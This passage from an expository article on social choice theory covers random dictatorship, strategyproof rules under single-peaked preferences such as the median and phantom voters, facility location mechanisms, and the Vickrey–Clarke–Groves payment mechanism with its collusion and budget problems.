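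The coin-toss scheme shows both parts. With three voters and three alternatives, a voter who swaps her top two alternatives moves a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 from her old first choice to her new one, because that is the chance that her ballot is drawn. If the other two voters disagree about this pair of alternatives, she moves another 1/6, the chance that the pair is drawn. If they agree, she moves only the first 1/6.

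### What unanimity leaves

Adding unanimity, the requirement that a favourite shared by everyone wins for certain, removes all the duple rules when there are three or more alternatives. A vote between *x* and *y* elects one of them even if everybody ranks *z* first, so the mixture can't give such a vote any weight. Each unilateral rule in the mixture must also elect *z* when everyone ranks *z* first. Since a unilateral rule depends on only one agent's ballot, it must always elect that agent's favourite, which makes the mixture a random dictatorship.

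*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) points out that the only random dictatorship that treats all agents alike is the one that gives each the same chance of being picked. It also shows that no extension of this rule to ballots with ties is both efficient and strategyproof.

The drawback appears whenever there is a good compromise. Suppose two agents choose among *a*, *b* and *c*. The first values *a* at 1 and *b* at 0, the second values *b* at 1 and *a* at 0, and both value *c* at 0.9.

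| Procedure | Chance of *a* | Chance of *b* | Chance of *c* | Expected utility for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a ballot | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Draw a pair, toss a coin if the vote is tied | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.63 |
| Choose *c* for certain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

Random dictatorship never picks the compromise *c*, so total utility averages 1 instead of 1.8. Changing the odds hardly helps. If the first agent decides with probability *p*, the two agents expect utilities of *p* and 1 − *p*, so both would prefer *c* for any *p* between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, one of them is close to being a dictator. Gibbard proves more generally that, unless one agent always decides, there are utilities at which every agent would rather have some compromise for certain than a random dictatorship.

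Drawing a pair does better here, but it violates unanimity. Even if both agents ranked *a* first, the draw would leave *a* out one time in three.

*Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a more extreme example. A thousand voters each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. Random dictatorship never selects that second choice. If each voter values her favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.9 and everything else at 0, random dictatorship gives her 0.001 on average.

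Whether to draw ballots or pairs of alternatives depends on the group's aim. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) gives two examples. If the aim is to elect alternatives that many agents rank first, the best strategyproof rules mix dictatorships. If the aim is to avoid alternatives that many agents rank last, the best ones mix majority votes between pairs.

No strategyproof random rule always elects a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote, when one exists. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that this follows from Gibbard's theorem. Drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them elects the Condorcet winner whenever it is one of the two, which has probability 2/*m* with *m* alternatives. The probability is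 2/3 with three alternatives and 1/5 with ten.

### Ballots with intensities

The rules so far use only rankings, so they can't favour *c* more when it is worth 0.9 to both agents than when it is worth 0.1. One remedy is to let agents state how strongly they feel, which can be done in a limited way without giving them a reason to lie. For example, one agent could choose between *b* for certain and a coin toss between *a* and *c*, and her choice would depend on how much she likes *b*.

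Gibbard showed in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) that little more is possible. He considered procedures with any finite set of strategies, which includes scoring ballots. If every agent has a dominant strategy whatever her utilities, the procedure is again a mixture of unilateral and duple ones. Intensity of preference has no influence in the duple ones, since an agent choosing between two alternatives wants the one she prefers to be as likely as possible. Intensity can matter only in the unilateral ones, where a single agent chooses among lotteries.

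Aanund Hylland removed the restriction to finitely many strategies in an unpublished 1980 paper. He proved that random dictatorships are the only rules that are both strategyproof and unanimous, even if agents report complete utility functions. Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof. Suppose the first agent's favourite is *a*, and the second ranks *b* first, with *a* extremely close behind and everything else well below. The second agent could claim that *a* is his favourite and, by unanimity, get it for certain. A strategyproof rule must give him at least as much expected utility when he reports honestly, so it must put nearly all the probability on *a* and *b*. The proof then extends this to other utilities. One of its later steps was faulty, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) replaced it in an erratum.

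The proof relies on differences in utility that can be arbitrarily small. Dutta and colleagues show that other rules become possible if unequal utilities must differ by some fixed minimum. As that minimum shrinks to zero, however, any sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship wherever it converges. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) show in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, without assuming unanimity, that any incentive-compatible voting mechanism that satisfies a continuity condition must ignore how strongly voters hold their preferences.

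A group can recover some of the loss if it no longer requires honesty to be each agent's best choice whatever the others report. Suppose the two agents in the table can each accept *c*, which wins if both do, and otherwise they draw a ballot. Both should accept, because each then gets 0.9 instead of an average of 0.5. But if the second agent's favourite were *c*, the first would get 0.9 by accepting and an average of 0.95 from the draw, so her best choice depends on what she believes about his preferences.

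In *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules*, Börgers and Smith (2011) prove that, for two agents, some procedures improve on random dictatorship in this way. Whatever the agents believe about each other, there is an equilibrium in which neither expects to do worse than under random dictatorship, and in some cases an agent expects to do better. These expectations can be wrong. If the first agent accepts *c* because he believes the second favours *b*, but the second actually values *c* at 1 and *a* at 0.95, total utility is 1.9, against 1.925 from the draw. Börgers and Smith also show that, judged by the agents' actual preferences, no procedure matches random dictatorship's total utility in every case and exceeds it in some.

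### Rules that return ties

A rule might instead return several tied winners and leave the final choice to a later step. Whether a voter gains by misreporting then depends on how that voter compares sets of alternatives.

In the earlier plurality example, the third voter, who prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*, can vote honestly and produce a three-way tie, or vote for *b* and elect it alone. A pessimist, who judges a set by its worst member, prefers the lie because it excludes *a*. An optimist, who judges a set by its best member, prefers the tie because *c* might still win. Now let her value *c* at 1, *b* at x and *a* at 0, and believe that *c* and *a* would win the tie with probabilities *q* and *s*. The lie pays if

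x > q / (q + s).

If she gives *a* any chance of winning, some value of x below 1 satisfies this. So whatever positive probabilities she gives the three alternatives, there is a strength of preference at which she benefits from lying.

Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, use this demanding test. They count a lie as manipulation only if, for any positive probabilities over the members of the honest set and of the new set, some utility function that fits the voter's ranking makes it pay. This amounts to asking whether an optimist or a pessimist would gain. Their theorem says that, with three or more alternatives, such a lie is always possible somewhere if the rule meets three conditions:

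- Every alternative is among the winners for some set of ballots.
- No voter's favourite is always the sole winner.
- There is a single winner whenever all the voters submit the same ranking, and also whenever all but one do and the remaining voter only swaps the top two.

Earlier extensions of the impossibility result to voting rules that allow ties assumed that voters agree on each alternative's odds of winning. Duggan and Schwartz object that voters often disagree about these odds. They note that when the House of Representatives settled the American presidential election of 1824, the result surprised some voters more than others.

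The third condition is needed because a rule could otherwise declare every alternative tied regardless of the ballots. A less absurd exception is the rule under which an alternative wins if anyone ranks it first. Neither an optimist nor a pessimist can gain by lying under this rule, but a voter may still gain if the group then breaks the tie by giving each winner an equal chance. Suppose she values *a* at 1, *b* at *x* and *c* at 0, with *x* between 0 and 1, and other voters have already put *a* and *c* among the winners. Her honest ballot gives her 1/2 on average. Ranking *b* first adds it to the draw and gives her (1 + *x*)/3, which is more whenever *x* is above 1/2. Weighting the draw by first-place votes would remove this incentive, but it would also turn the rule into random dictatorship.

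The random dictatorship result also holds when the rule itself draws a set of winners by lot. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) proves this for agents who judge sets by conditional expected utility.

### The case for and against random dictatorship

If every ballot is equally likely to be drawn, an alternative's probability of winning is its share of first-place votes. A group with 30 per cent of the voters gets its way 30 per cent of the time, while under majority rule it might lose every vote. Voters gain nothing by studying the polls, and supporters of an unpopular candidate have no reason to abandon her. Scholars have also considered the idea for politics. *Lottery Voting* (2010) cites Akhil Reed Amar's 1984 article in the *Yale Law Journal*.

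Choosing by lot secures only limited honesty, however, because only the top choice on each ballot matters. A voter has no reason to lie about the rest of her ranking, but also no reason to fill it in carefully. Sometimes drawing two options at random and using the ballots to choose between them would give her a reason to take care, but an option that every voter ranks first could then lose.

Random dictatorship also ignores how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Suppose 60 voters value *x* at 1 and *y* at 0.9, while 40 value *y* at 1 and *x* at 0. Electing *y* would give a total utility of 94, and electing *x* only 60. Random dictatorship elects *x* with probability 0.6, so total utility averages 73.6. Majority rule would do worse, because it would always elect *x* here.

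The strongest objection to drawing a ballot at random is the risk. An alternative that one voter in a hundred ranks first and the rest dread has a one per cent chance of winning. Repeating the draw over many decisions evens out the luck, but it can still miss compromises that would leave everyone better off. Over a hundred decisions like the one in the table, each agent would get about 50 units of utility, compared with 90 from always choosing *c*.

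Gibbard judged every mixture of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" for making community decisions. That judgment seems too harsh for small, recurring choices with no good compromise, such as which member of a film club picks the next film, but it is much harder to dispute when a group decides only once and can't undo the result.

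## Which limits on preferences make honesty safe?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the alternatives in any order, but in many decisions only some rankings are plausible. When a town sets a tax rate or housemates set a thermostat, the options lie on a line, and someone who likes 19 degrees best will usually prefer 20 to 22 and 18 to 15. Her preferences are single-peaked, meaning that she has one favorite point, the peak, and prefers the nearer of any two points on the same side of it. She may rank points on opposite sides either way, so she may prefer 22 to 18. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, the group can use a deterministic rule that treats all voters alike and never rewards lying.

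### The mean and the median

Suppose three agents must choose a number from 0 to 10, and their peaks are 3, 5 and 10. If they take the mean of their reports, honest reports give 6. The agent at 3 can report 0 instead, which lowers the mean to 5, closer to her peak.

If they take the median, honest reports give 5. The agent at 3 can report any number up to 5 without changing the result, and a report above 5 moves the result further from her peak. The same argument works for any odd number of agents. An agent whose peak is the median already has what she wants. An agent whose peak is below the median can't lower it, because her report already counts on the low side however extreme it is. She can only raise the median, by reporting a number above it. The directions are reversed for an agent whose peak is above the median.

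The others' reports have two middle values, and the agent's menu is the range between them, because her own report can bring about any result in that range. For the agent at 3, the menu runs from 5 to 10. If she reports her true peak, the median is the point on the menu nearest that peak, which is her favourite point on the menu when preferences are single-peaked.

Groups can't gain by misreporting either. Suppose some agents coordinate their reports and raise the median from *m* to a higher number. A majority of agents have peaks at or below *m*, and the median could not have risen if they had all still reported numbers at or below *m*. So at least one member of the group has a peak at or below *m* but reported a number above it, and is now worse off. According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), resistance to individual manipulation and resistance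 to group manipulation are equivalent when preferences are single-peaked. The guarantee doesn't cover bribes, so the agent at 3 could still pay the agent at 5 to report 4.

The economist Duncan Black argued in 1948 that many political choices have this one-dimensional form. He showed that with an odd number of voters, the median peak also wins under pairwise majority rule, as Weymark (2011) recounts in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*. Voters with peaks at or below the median are a majority, and they all prefer it to any higher number. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers it to any lower number.

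The earlier majority cycle, with the rankings *a b c*, *b c a* and *c a b*, therefore can't occur. When three options lie on a line, the middle one is nobody's last choice, but in the cycle each option is last for someone. Reny's proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also fails here, because each of the three alternatives is last on some ballot in profile 3.

### Phantom votes

The median is one member of a large family. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask each agent only for her peak. He proved that such a rule is strategyproof and treats *n* agents alike if and only if there are *n* + 1 fixed numbers for which the result is always

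median(p₁, …, pₙ, c₀, …, cₙ),

where the *p*s are the reported peaks and the *c*s are the fixed numbers. The fixed numbers act like the votes of extra agents who never change their minds, and Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, called such agents phantoms.

With a single agent, the phantoms are the endpoints *a* and *b* of her menu, which is an interval. A strategyproof rule must give her the point in that interval nearest her peak, which is the median of *a*, *b* and the peak. Weymark's proof then adds agents one at a time. For any number of agents, one can find the phantom *c*ₖ by applying the rule when *k* agents report the top of the scale and the others report the bottom. It doesn't matter which *k* agents report the top, because the rule treats all agents alike.

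With three agents on a scale from 0 to 10, the plain median has phantoms at 0, 0, 10 and 10, which cancel out. If a rule is efficient, meaning it never picks a point when everyone would prefer another, the lowest phantom must be at the bottom of the scale and the highest at the top. These two cancel, so *n* − 1 phantoms are enough to describe the rule.

Moulin assumed that a rule uses only the peaks. Weymark shows that for a strategyproof rule this is equivalent to assuming that the possible results have no gaps between them. Every efficient strategyproof rule meets this condition.

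Other phantoms give quite different rules. Suppose two agents use a single phantom at 4. If both peaks are above 4, the rule picks the lower one, and if both are below 4, it picks the higher one. If the peaks lie on either side of 4, the result is 4. So 4 is a default, which the agents leave only if both want to move in the same direction, and only as far as the agent with the peak closer to 4 wants to go.

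Spacing the phantoms evenly makes the rule behave more like the mean. For three agents, the two phantoms that matter are at 3⅓ and 6⅔. If the agents' peaks are 0, 0 and 10, the plain median is 0 regardless of the third agent's peak, while the evenly spaced rule gives 3⅓, the same as the mean. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) credits Freeman and colleagues with proving that, for dividing a budget between two uses, no other anonymous, continuous and strategyproof rule is proportional in this way. The paper also shows that the rule gives the highest expected welfare of any strategyproof rule if all peaks are equally likely and losses grow with the square of the distance from the peak.

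Strategic agents who know each other's peaks reach the same result under the mean as under the phantom rule. In equilibrium, anyone who wants a lower result reports 0 and anyone who wants a higher one reports 10. With peaks at 3, 5 and 10, the reports become 0, 5 and 10. Their mean is 5, which is also the median of the three peaks and the two phantoms. The phantom rule produces this result without requiring anyone to exaggerate or to know the others' peaks.

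If a rule doesn't have to treat agents alike, it may need up to 2ⁿ fixed numbers, one for each group of the n agents. This wider family includes dictatorship and a rule that Border and Jordan found in the oil industry. From 1954, the companies in the Iranian Consortium each proposed a total annual output, and the consortium chose the highest level that members with at least 70 per cent of the shares had proposed or exceeded. Suppose members with 40, 35 and 25 per cent propose 100, 80 and 60. The result is 80, and neither the first member nor the third can move it closer to what they want by exaggerating.

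More rules are safe when the group knows more about preferences. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, study agents who care only about an outcome's distance from their peaks, and show that strategyproof rules may then have jumps. For example, a rule could choose +1 if anyone's peak is above 0 and −1 otherwise. This rule is strategyproof only because preferences are symmetric. If everyone's peak were 0 and one agent preferred +1 to −1, she could gain by reporting a positive peak.

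### Several issues at once

A council that sets a schools budget and a bus budget could take the median of its members' reported ideals separately for each. Honesty is safe if each member prefers one outcome to another whenever, on every issue, the first lies between her ideal and the second or equals one of them. *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, 1993) introduced a condition of this type as the multidimensional version of single-peakedness.

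Honesty is again safe because of the agent's menus. On each issue, her menu is an interval, and an honest report gives her the point in it nearest her ideal. On every issue, the resulting combination lies between her ideal and any other combination she could reach, so she prefers it.

Border and Jordan studied a large class of separable preferences, under which an agent's ranking of bus budgets doesn't depend on the schools budget. They proved that if a strategyproof rule always chooses the agents' ideal outcome when they all share one, it must decide each issue separately using a rule from Moulin's family, though the rule may differ between issues.

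The result can be inefficient. Suppose three agents are choosing how much attention to give three projects, and each wants to give 10 units to a different project and nothing to the other two. The median for each project is 0. If the agents judge outcomes by straight-line distance from their ideals, they would all prefer giving each project 3⅓ units, which is about 8.2 from each ideal instead of 10.

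#### When the issues interact

Now suppose that one agent wants to spend 5 on schools and 5 on buses, but thinks larger schools are worth more if there are more buses to fill them. If *x* is the schools budget and *y* the bus budget, her utility might be

−(x − 5)² − (y − 5)² + (x − 5)(y − 5).

The other two agents report 0 and 10 for schools, and both report 9 for buses. If she is honest, the medians are 5 for schools and 9 for buses, and her utility is −16. She can't change the bus budget, but reporting 7 for schools raises her utility to −12.

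Honesty becomes unsafe when the amount an agent wants to spend on schools depends on the bus budget the group chooses. Wanting both large schools and many buses does not by itself cause this problem.

The general result fails if preferences include even slight interactions. Border and Jordan prove that any strategyproof rule that respects unanimous ideals is dictatorial when agents can have utilities like the one above, with interaction terms of any size up to some limit, however small. Their explanation starts with two agents, one of whom sets *x* while the other sets *y*. If the first agent's choice of *x* depends on *y*, the second can influence *x* through his report on *y*, so he has a reason to misstate the *y* he wants.

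This proof lets agents differ in how they think the issues interact. If everyone had the same interaction term as the agent above, the council could instead vote on total spending and on the difference between the two budgets. These new issues wouldn't interact, so taking the median of each would be safe, provided that limits on the budgets don't interfere.

#### Why the feasible set should be a box

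Deciding each issue separately also assumes that the group can combine any feasible result on one issue with any feasible result on another. Geometrically, the feasible outcomes must form a box. A shared budget breaks this assumption, as Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, illustrate with three agents who divide at most one unit of money between two uses:

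| | First use | Second use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's ideal | 5/8 | 2/8 | 7/8 |
| Agent 2's ideal | 4/8 | 2/8 | 6/8 |
| Agent 3's ideal | 2/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 |
| Median on the first, highest report on the second | 4/8 | 5/8 | 9/8 |

Both rules come from Moulin's family and each ideal is affordable, but the combined result is not.

Scaling both amounts down until they fit restores the incentive to lie. With honest reports, the scaled result is 4/9 for the first use and 5/9 for the second. If agent 3 instead reports 1/6 and 5/6, the unscaled result is 1/2 and 5/6, which scales down to 3/8 and 5/8. She gets exactly what she wants on the second use and comes closer to it on the first.

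In this example, taking the median on both uses would have been affordable. Barberà and colleagues work out when such rules stay within the budget in general. Suppose *n* agents vote on *m* uses, and each use receives the largest amount that at least *Q* agents asked for. The total is always affordable only if

mQ > (m − 1)n.

For three agents, the median corresponds to *Q* = 2. It passes with two uses, since 4 is greater than 3, but not with three, since 6 is not greater than 6. Suppose each agent wants to split the money equally between a different pair of the three uses. The median is then 1/2 for every use, or 3/2 in total. Only *Q* = 3 passes with three uses, and it gives each use the smallest amount anyone requested. Here that amount is always zero, so the group would spend nothing.

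Barberà and colleagues also show that non-dictatorial strategyproof rules exist for many oddly shaped feasible sets, at least when every agent's ideal outcome is feasible. Some of these rules are poor, such as one that lets a single agent decide everything inside a certain region and requires unanimity to leave it.

### What honesty costs when placing a facility

Computer scientists have measured how much a group loses by insisting on strategyproofness. In 2009 Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed approximate mechanism design without money, and their main example was placing a facility on a street. Each agent reports where she lives and wants the facility as close to her as possible. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) suggests that a planner might minimize the total distance for a library and the largest distance for a fire station.

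The approximation ratio compares the location a mechanism chooses with the best location a planner could choose if she knew where everyone lived. A ratio of 2 means the cost is never more than twice the lowest possible.

For total distance, honesty costs nothing. Moving the facility away from the median takes it further from at least half of the agents and brings it closer to at most half, so the total can't fall. With homes at 3, 5 and 10, the total is 7 at the median and 8 at the mean. (The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances, which is why fitting a number by absolute error instead of squared error gives a median.)

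To minimize the largest distance any agent must travel, the best location is the midpoint between the two outermost homes, but either outermost agent can shift the midpoint by exaggerating. The median is strategyproof and has a ratio of 2, meaning that its largest distance is never more than twice the best possible. No deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a lower ratio. To see why, suppose two agents report 0 and 1, and the mechanism has a ratio below 2. It must choose some point *y* strictly between them, because at either end the largest distance would be 1, twice the best possible. Now suppose the second agent lives at *y*. If she reports *y*, the mechanism must choose a point strictly between 0 and *y*, for the same reason. If she reports 1, it chooses *y*, so she gains by lying and the mechanism is not strategyproof.

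Chance helps here. A mechanism that Procaccia and Tennenholtz called Left-Right-Middle puts the facility at the leftmost report with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4 and at the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the outermost homes are a distance *L* apart, the expected largest distance is

L/4 + L/4 + (1/2)(L/2) = 3L/4,

which is 3/2 times the lowest possible value of *L*/2.

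The probabilities are chosen so that exaggerating doesn't help. If the leftmost agent reports a location *d* further left, the midpoint moves *d*/2 towards her, which reduces her average distance to the chosen location by *d*/4. But the left location moves *d* away from her, which increases her average distance by *d*/4, so she gains nothing. An agent living between the two outermost homes can't do better by pretending to live beyond one of them.

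*Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) also covers objectives between these two. For example, a planner could minimize the square root of the sum of squared distances, which gives long distances more weight than the plain total does.

| Quantity to minimize | Best ratio without chance | Ratio with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of summed squared distances | 1.41 | 1.21 |
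| Largest distance | 2 | 1.5 |

The figure of 1.5 is the best possible, while a mechanism by Feldman and Wilf achieves 1.21. All these ratios describe the worst case. With homes at 3, 5 and 10, the farthest home is 5 from the median and 3.5 from the midpoint, a ratio of about 1.43.

Less is known about placing facilities in a plane. Taking the median of each coordinate is still strategyproof there if agents care only about straight-line distance. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (2026) investigates the best approximation ratios that strategyproof mechanisms can achieve in the plane for objectives between total and largest distance.

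### How close are real preferences to single-peaked?

Single-peakedness is a demanding condition, and real preferences may seldom meet it. An agent's last choice must be at one end of the line, her second-to-last at one end of what remains, and so on. A given line therefore allows only 2ᵐ⁻¹ of the *m*! possible rankings of *m* options. With ten options, that is 512 out of 3,628,800.

The evidence from elections partly supports the objection. In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* (2013), Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier examined real ballots from two sets of election data. They found voters' rankings far from single-peaked on any one line, but nearly single-peaked in two dimensions. The two-dimensional result is of limited help because the candidates don't cover every combination of positions, so the point that is the median on each dimension may not match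 any candidate.

Discussion may bring preferences closer to being single-peaked. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean compared people's rankings before and after organized deliberation. The rankings moved closer to single-peaked, especially on less prominent issues, even though people did not generally come to agree more.

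Under the median, honesty is also safe for any agent with single-peaked preferences, even if other agents' preferences aren't single-peaked. The proof uses only her own preferences and holds whatever the others report. If nine agents in ten have single-peaked preferences, those nine still have no reason to lie.

Under the median rule, a voter whose preferences are not single-peaked may gain by misreporting. Suppose a parent would most like to spend 10 on public schools, but will send her children to a private school if spending is below 9, and would then rather pay as little tax as possible. If the other two voters report 3 and 8, her honest report of 10 makes the median 8. Reporting 0 makes it 3, which she prefers.

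## Can payments buy honest reports?

Voters can exaggerate on a ballot without paying for it. If a group can charge its members for their influence on the outcome, the right charges ensure that no member can gain by misreporting, for any number of alternatives and any preferences over them. The group can then also choose the alternative with the highest total value. But these payments invite collusion and generally leave the group with a surplus or a deficit. Any other payments that achieve the same results also generally leave a surplus or a deficit.

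The theory assumes that agents can express their preferences in money. If alternative *a* is worth *v*(*a*) to an agent and she pays *p*, her utility is *v*(*a*) − *p*. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. They imply that an extra pound matters as much to her when she is rich as when she is poor, so her wealth doesn't affect what she would pay to have one alternative instead of another. This is plausible for small sums and less so for large ones. Adding up values across agents also treats a pound as equally important to everybody, which favours people who can afford to offer more.

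### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* starts with the sale of a single item. If the seller gives it away to whoever claims to value it most, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays her own bid, she has reason to bid below her value, because an honest bid leaves her with no gain. The solution is to charge her the second-highest bid. Her own bid then affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If she values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 9, any winning bid gets her the item for 9. If the highest rival bid is 11, she can win only by paying more than the item is worth to her.

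William Vickrey analysed auctions in this way in 1961. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 studied public projects such as bridges and highways, as Milgrom (2012) recounts in *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms*. In the general mechanism, known as VCG, each agent reports how much she values every alternative. The mechanism selects the alternative with the highest total reported value and charges each agent an amount equal to the loss she causes the others.

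To calculate that loss for one agent, write S(*b*) for the total value the others report for an alternative *b*. Without her, they would get the alternative with the highest S(*b*). With her, they get S(*a*), where *a* is the alternative the mechanism chooses. So she pays

max S(b) − S(a),

and her utility is

v(a) + S(a) − max S(b).

The last term doesn't depend on her report, so she wants the mechanism to choose the *a* that makes v(a) + S(a) as large as possible. It does this if she reports her values honestly. She can't do better by lying, whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. If nobody attaches a negative value to any alternative, an honest agent also never loses by taking part, because v(a) + S(a) is at least as large as every S(*b*).

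Consider an agent who values X at 10, and two others who value Y at 6 and 3. None of them attaches any value to the other alternative. X wins by 10 to 9. Without the first agent, the other two would have got Y, worth 9 to them, so she pays 9. They pay nothing, because X would have won without either of them. Each agent in effect faces a menu with prices that depend only on the others' reports:

| Agent | Price of X | Price of Y | Best choice for her |
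|---|---|---|---|
| First (X worth 10) | 9 | 0 | X, for a net gain of 1 |
| Second (Y worth 6) | 0 | 7 | X, for a net gain of 0 |
| Third (Y worth 3) | 0 | 4 | X, for a net gain of 0 |

At these prices, X is every agent's best choice from her own menu, which is rarely possible under a voting rule without payments. The second and third agents still like Y better than X, but not enough to pay the prices of 7 and 4 for it.

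### Collusion

Neither supporter of Y can gain by lying alone. If the second agent reports 12, Y wins by 15 to 10, but she pays 7 for an outcome worth 6 to her. If both supporters report 12, Y wins by 24 to 10 and neither pays anything, because Y would still beat X by 12 to 10 even with one of them absent. They gain 6 and 3, but the total value of the decision falls from 10 to 9.

The two agents need little trust to do this. Once the second reports 12, the third gets Y free even if she reports her true value of 3. Her lie only saves the second agent from paying 7, so she gains nothing by breaking the agreement.

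Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, observe that any two agents can gain a lot by both announcing huge false values. In the version they study, each agent receives the sum of the others' reported values if the project goes ahead, so colluders also inflate each other's subsidies. A person who can register under two names can do this alone.

Green and Laffont add that the incentive to be honest weakens as the population grows, because a single report is less likely to change the decision. Asking only a random sample helps with both problems, since conspirators have more trouble finding each other and each report matters more. It also reduces the subsidies, though the sample may not reflect what the whole population wants. Treating the subsidies as a pure loss, Green and Laffont find that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of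 the population. In one of their simulations, the best size was 238 for a population of a million and 1,300 for a population of 100 million.

### Why the budget does not balance

The 9 that the first agent pays causes a problem whether it leaves the group or goes to the other two agents. If it leaves the group, the three agents gain a total of 1, although choosing Y without payments would have given them 9. If the other two agents split it, they have a reason to lie. The second agent could report 6.9 instead of 6, which leaves X the winner but raises the payment to 9.9 and her share from 4.5 to 4.95.

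Groves showed that honesty remains dominant if the term max S(b) is replaced by any amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Laffont and Green (1977) proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that only these Groves payments make honesty dominant in a mechanism that always chooses the alternative with the highest total value. Their result assumes that agents have quasilinear preferences and may value the alternatives in any way.

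In the example, X wins when the first agent reports more than 9, so she must pay exactly 9 more for X than for Y. If X cost 8 more, an agent who valued it at 8.5 would gain by reporting 9.5. If it cost 9.5 more, an agent who valued it at 9.2 would gain by reporting 8. The designer can add a fixed amount to both prices but can't change the difference between them.

Limiting the values agents may have seldom helps. Holmström (1979) proves in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* that the result still holds if the set of possible valuations is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two members. The result can fail if values come in steps. Nisan points out that if all values must be whole numbers, a small change in price needn't give anyone a reason to lie.

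Groves payments can't always balance the budget. Let two agents decide on a project that each may value at any positive or negative number, and let *W* be the total value of the decision, which is zero if they reject the project. Their two payments add up to

h₁ + h₂ − W,

where *h*₁ depends only on the second agent's report and *h*₂ only on the first's. If the payments always balance, *W* always equals h₁ + h₂. Raising the first agent's value from −1 to 1 must then change *W* by the same amount whatever the second agent's value is. But if the second agent's value is 1, *W* rises from 0 to 2, and if it is −1, *W* stays at 0.

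Sometimes the mechanism runs a deficit instead. If a bridge costs 10 and three citizens value it at 6, 5 and 3, it is worth building. The first citizen is pivotal because the other two together value it at only 8, so she pays the remaining 2. The second is also pivotal and pays 1, because the others value it at 9. The third pays nothing because the others' values already exceed the cost. The mechanism collects 3 and needs another 7. Nisan shows that no efficient strategyproof mechanism can recover the cost of such projects if honest citizens must never lose by taking part.

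### Which decisions can payments support?

A group might instead want to choose the alternative whose worst-off agent is best off. No payments can make honesty dominant under this rule. Suppose one agent values *a* at 5 and *b* at 3. If the other agent values *a* at 0 and *b* at 1, the rule chooses *b*, because the lowest value is 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*. If she values *a* at 5 and *b* at 10, it chooses *a*, because the lowest value is now 5 for *a* and 3 for *b*. She will be honest in the first case only if *b* costs her at most 1 more than *a*, and in the second only if *b* costs her at least 5 more.

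The rule violates weak monotonicity, which requires that if a change in one agent's values moves the choice from *b* to *a*, her value for *a* must not have fallen relative to her value for *b*. Every rule that payments can make strategyproof satisfies this condition, but the condition isn't always enough. The next table describes an agent with three possible sets of values and a rule that gives her the same outcome as her second choice each time:

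| Agent's values | *a* | *b* | *c* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 1 | 2 | 0 | *a* |
| Second possibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | *b* |
| Third possibility | 2 | 0 | 1 | *c* |

The rule satisfies weak monotonicity, and suitable prices exist for any two of the rows. For all three, however, *b* must cost at least 1 more than *a*, *c* at least 1 more than *b*, and *a* at least 1 more than *c*, which is impossible.

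Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 condition, cyclic monotonicity, rules out such circles. Hold the others' reports fixed and take any finite list of valuations *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ that an agent might have. If the rule chooses *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ for them, the condition requires

v₁(a₁) + v₂(a₂) + … + vₖ(aₖ) ≥ v₁(a₂) + v₂(a₃) + … + vₖ(a₁).

In the table, the left side is 3 and the right side is 6. The condition is necessary because honesty requires a person with each valuation to prefer that valuation's outcome to the next one, after prices. When we add up these inequalities around the circle, the prices cancel and leave the condition. It is also sufficient, which *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) explains with a network whose points are possible reports. If no closed route through the network has a negative total, we can calculate suitable payments from it.

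Rochet's theorem assumes quasilinear preferences but, as *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes, it doesn't require the set of possible valuations to be convex. *Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) states that when the set is convex and there are finitely many outcomes, the simpler test of weak monotonicity is enough to guarantee that some payments make honesty dominant. The three possibilities in the table don't form a convex set, because the agent can't have values in between. *Convex Choice* (2024) extends Saks and Yu's earlier version of the result for convex sets to further cases in which the difference in value between any two outcomes only rises or only falls along a straight line between two types of agent.

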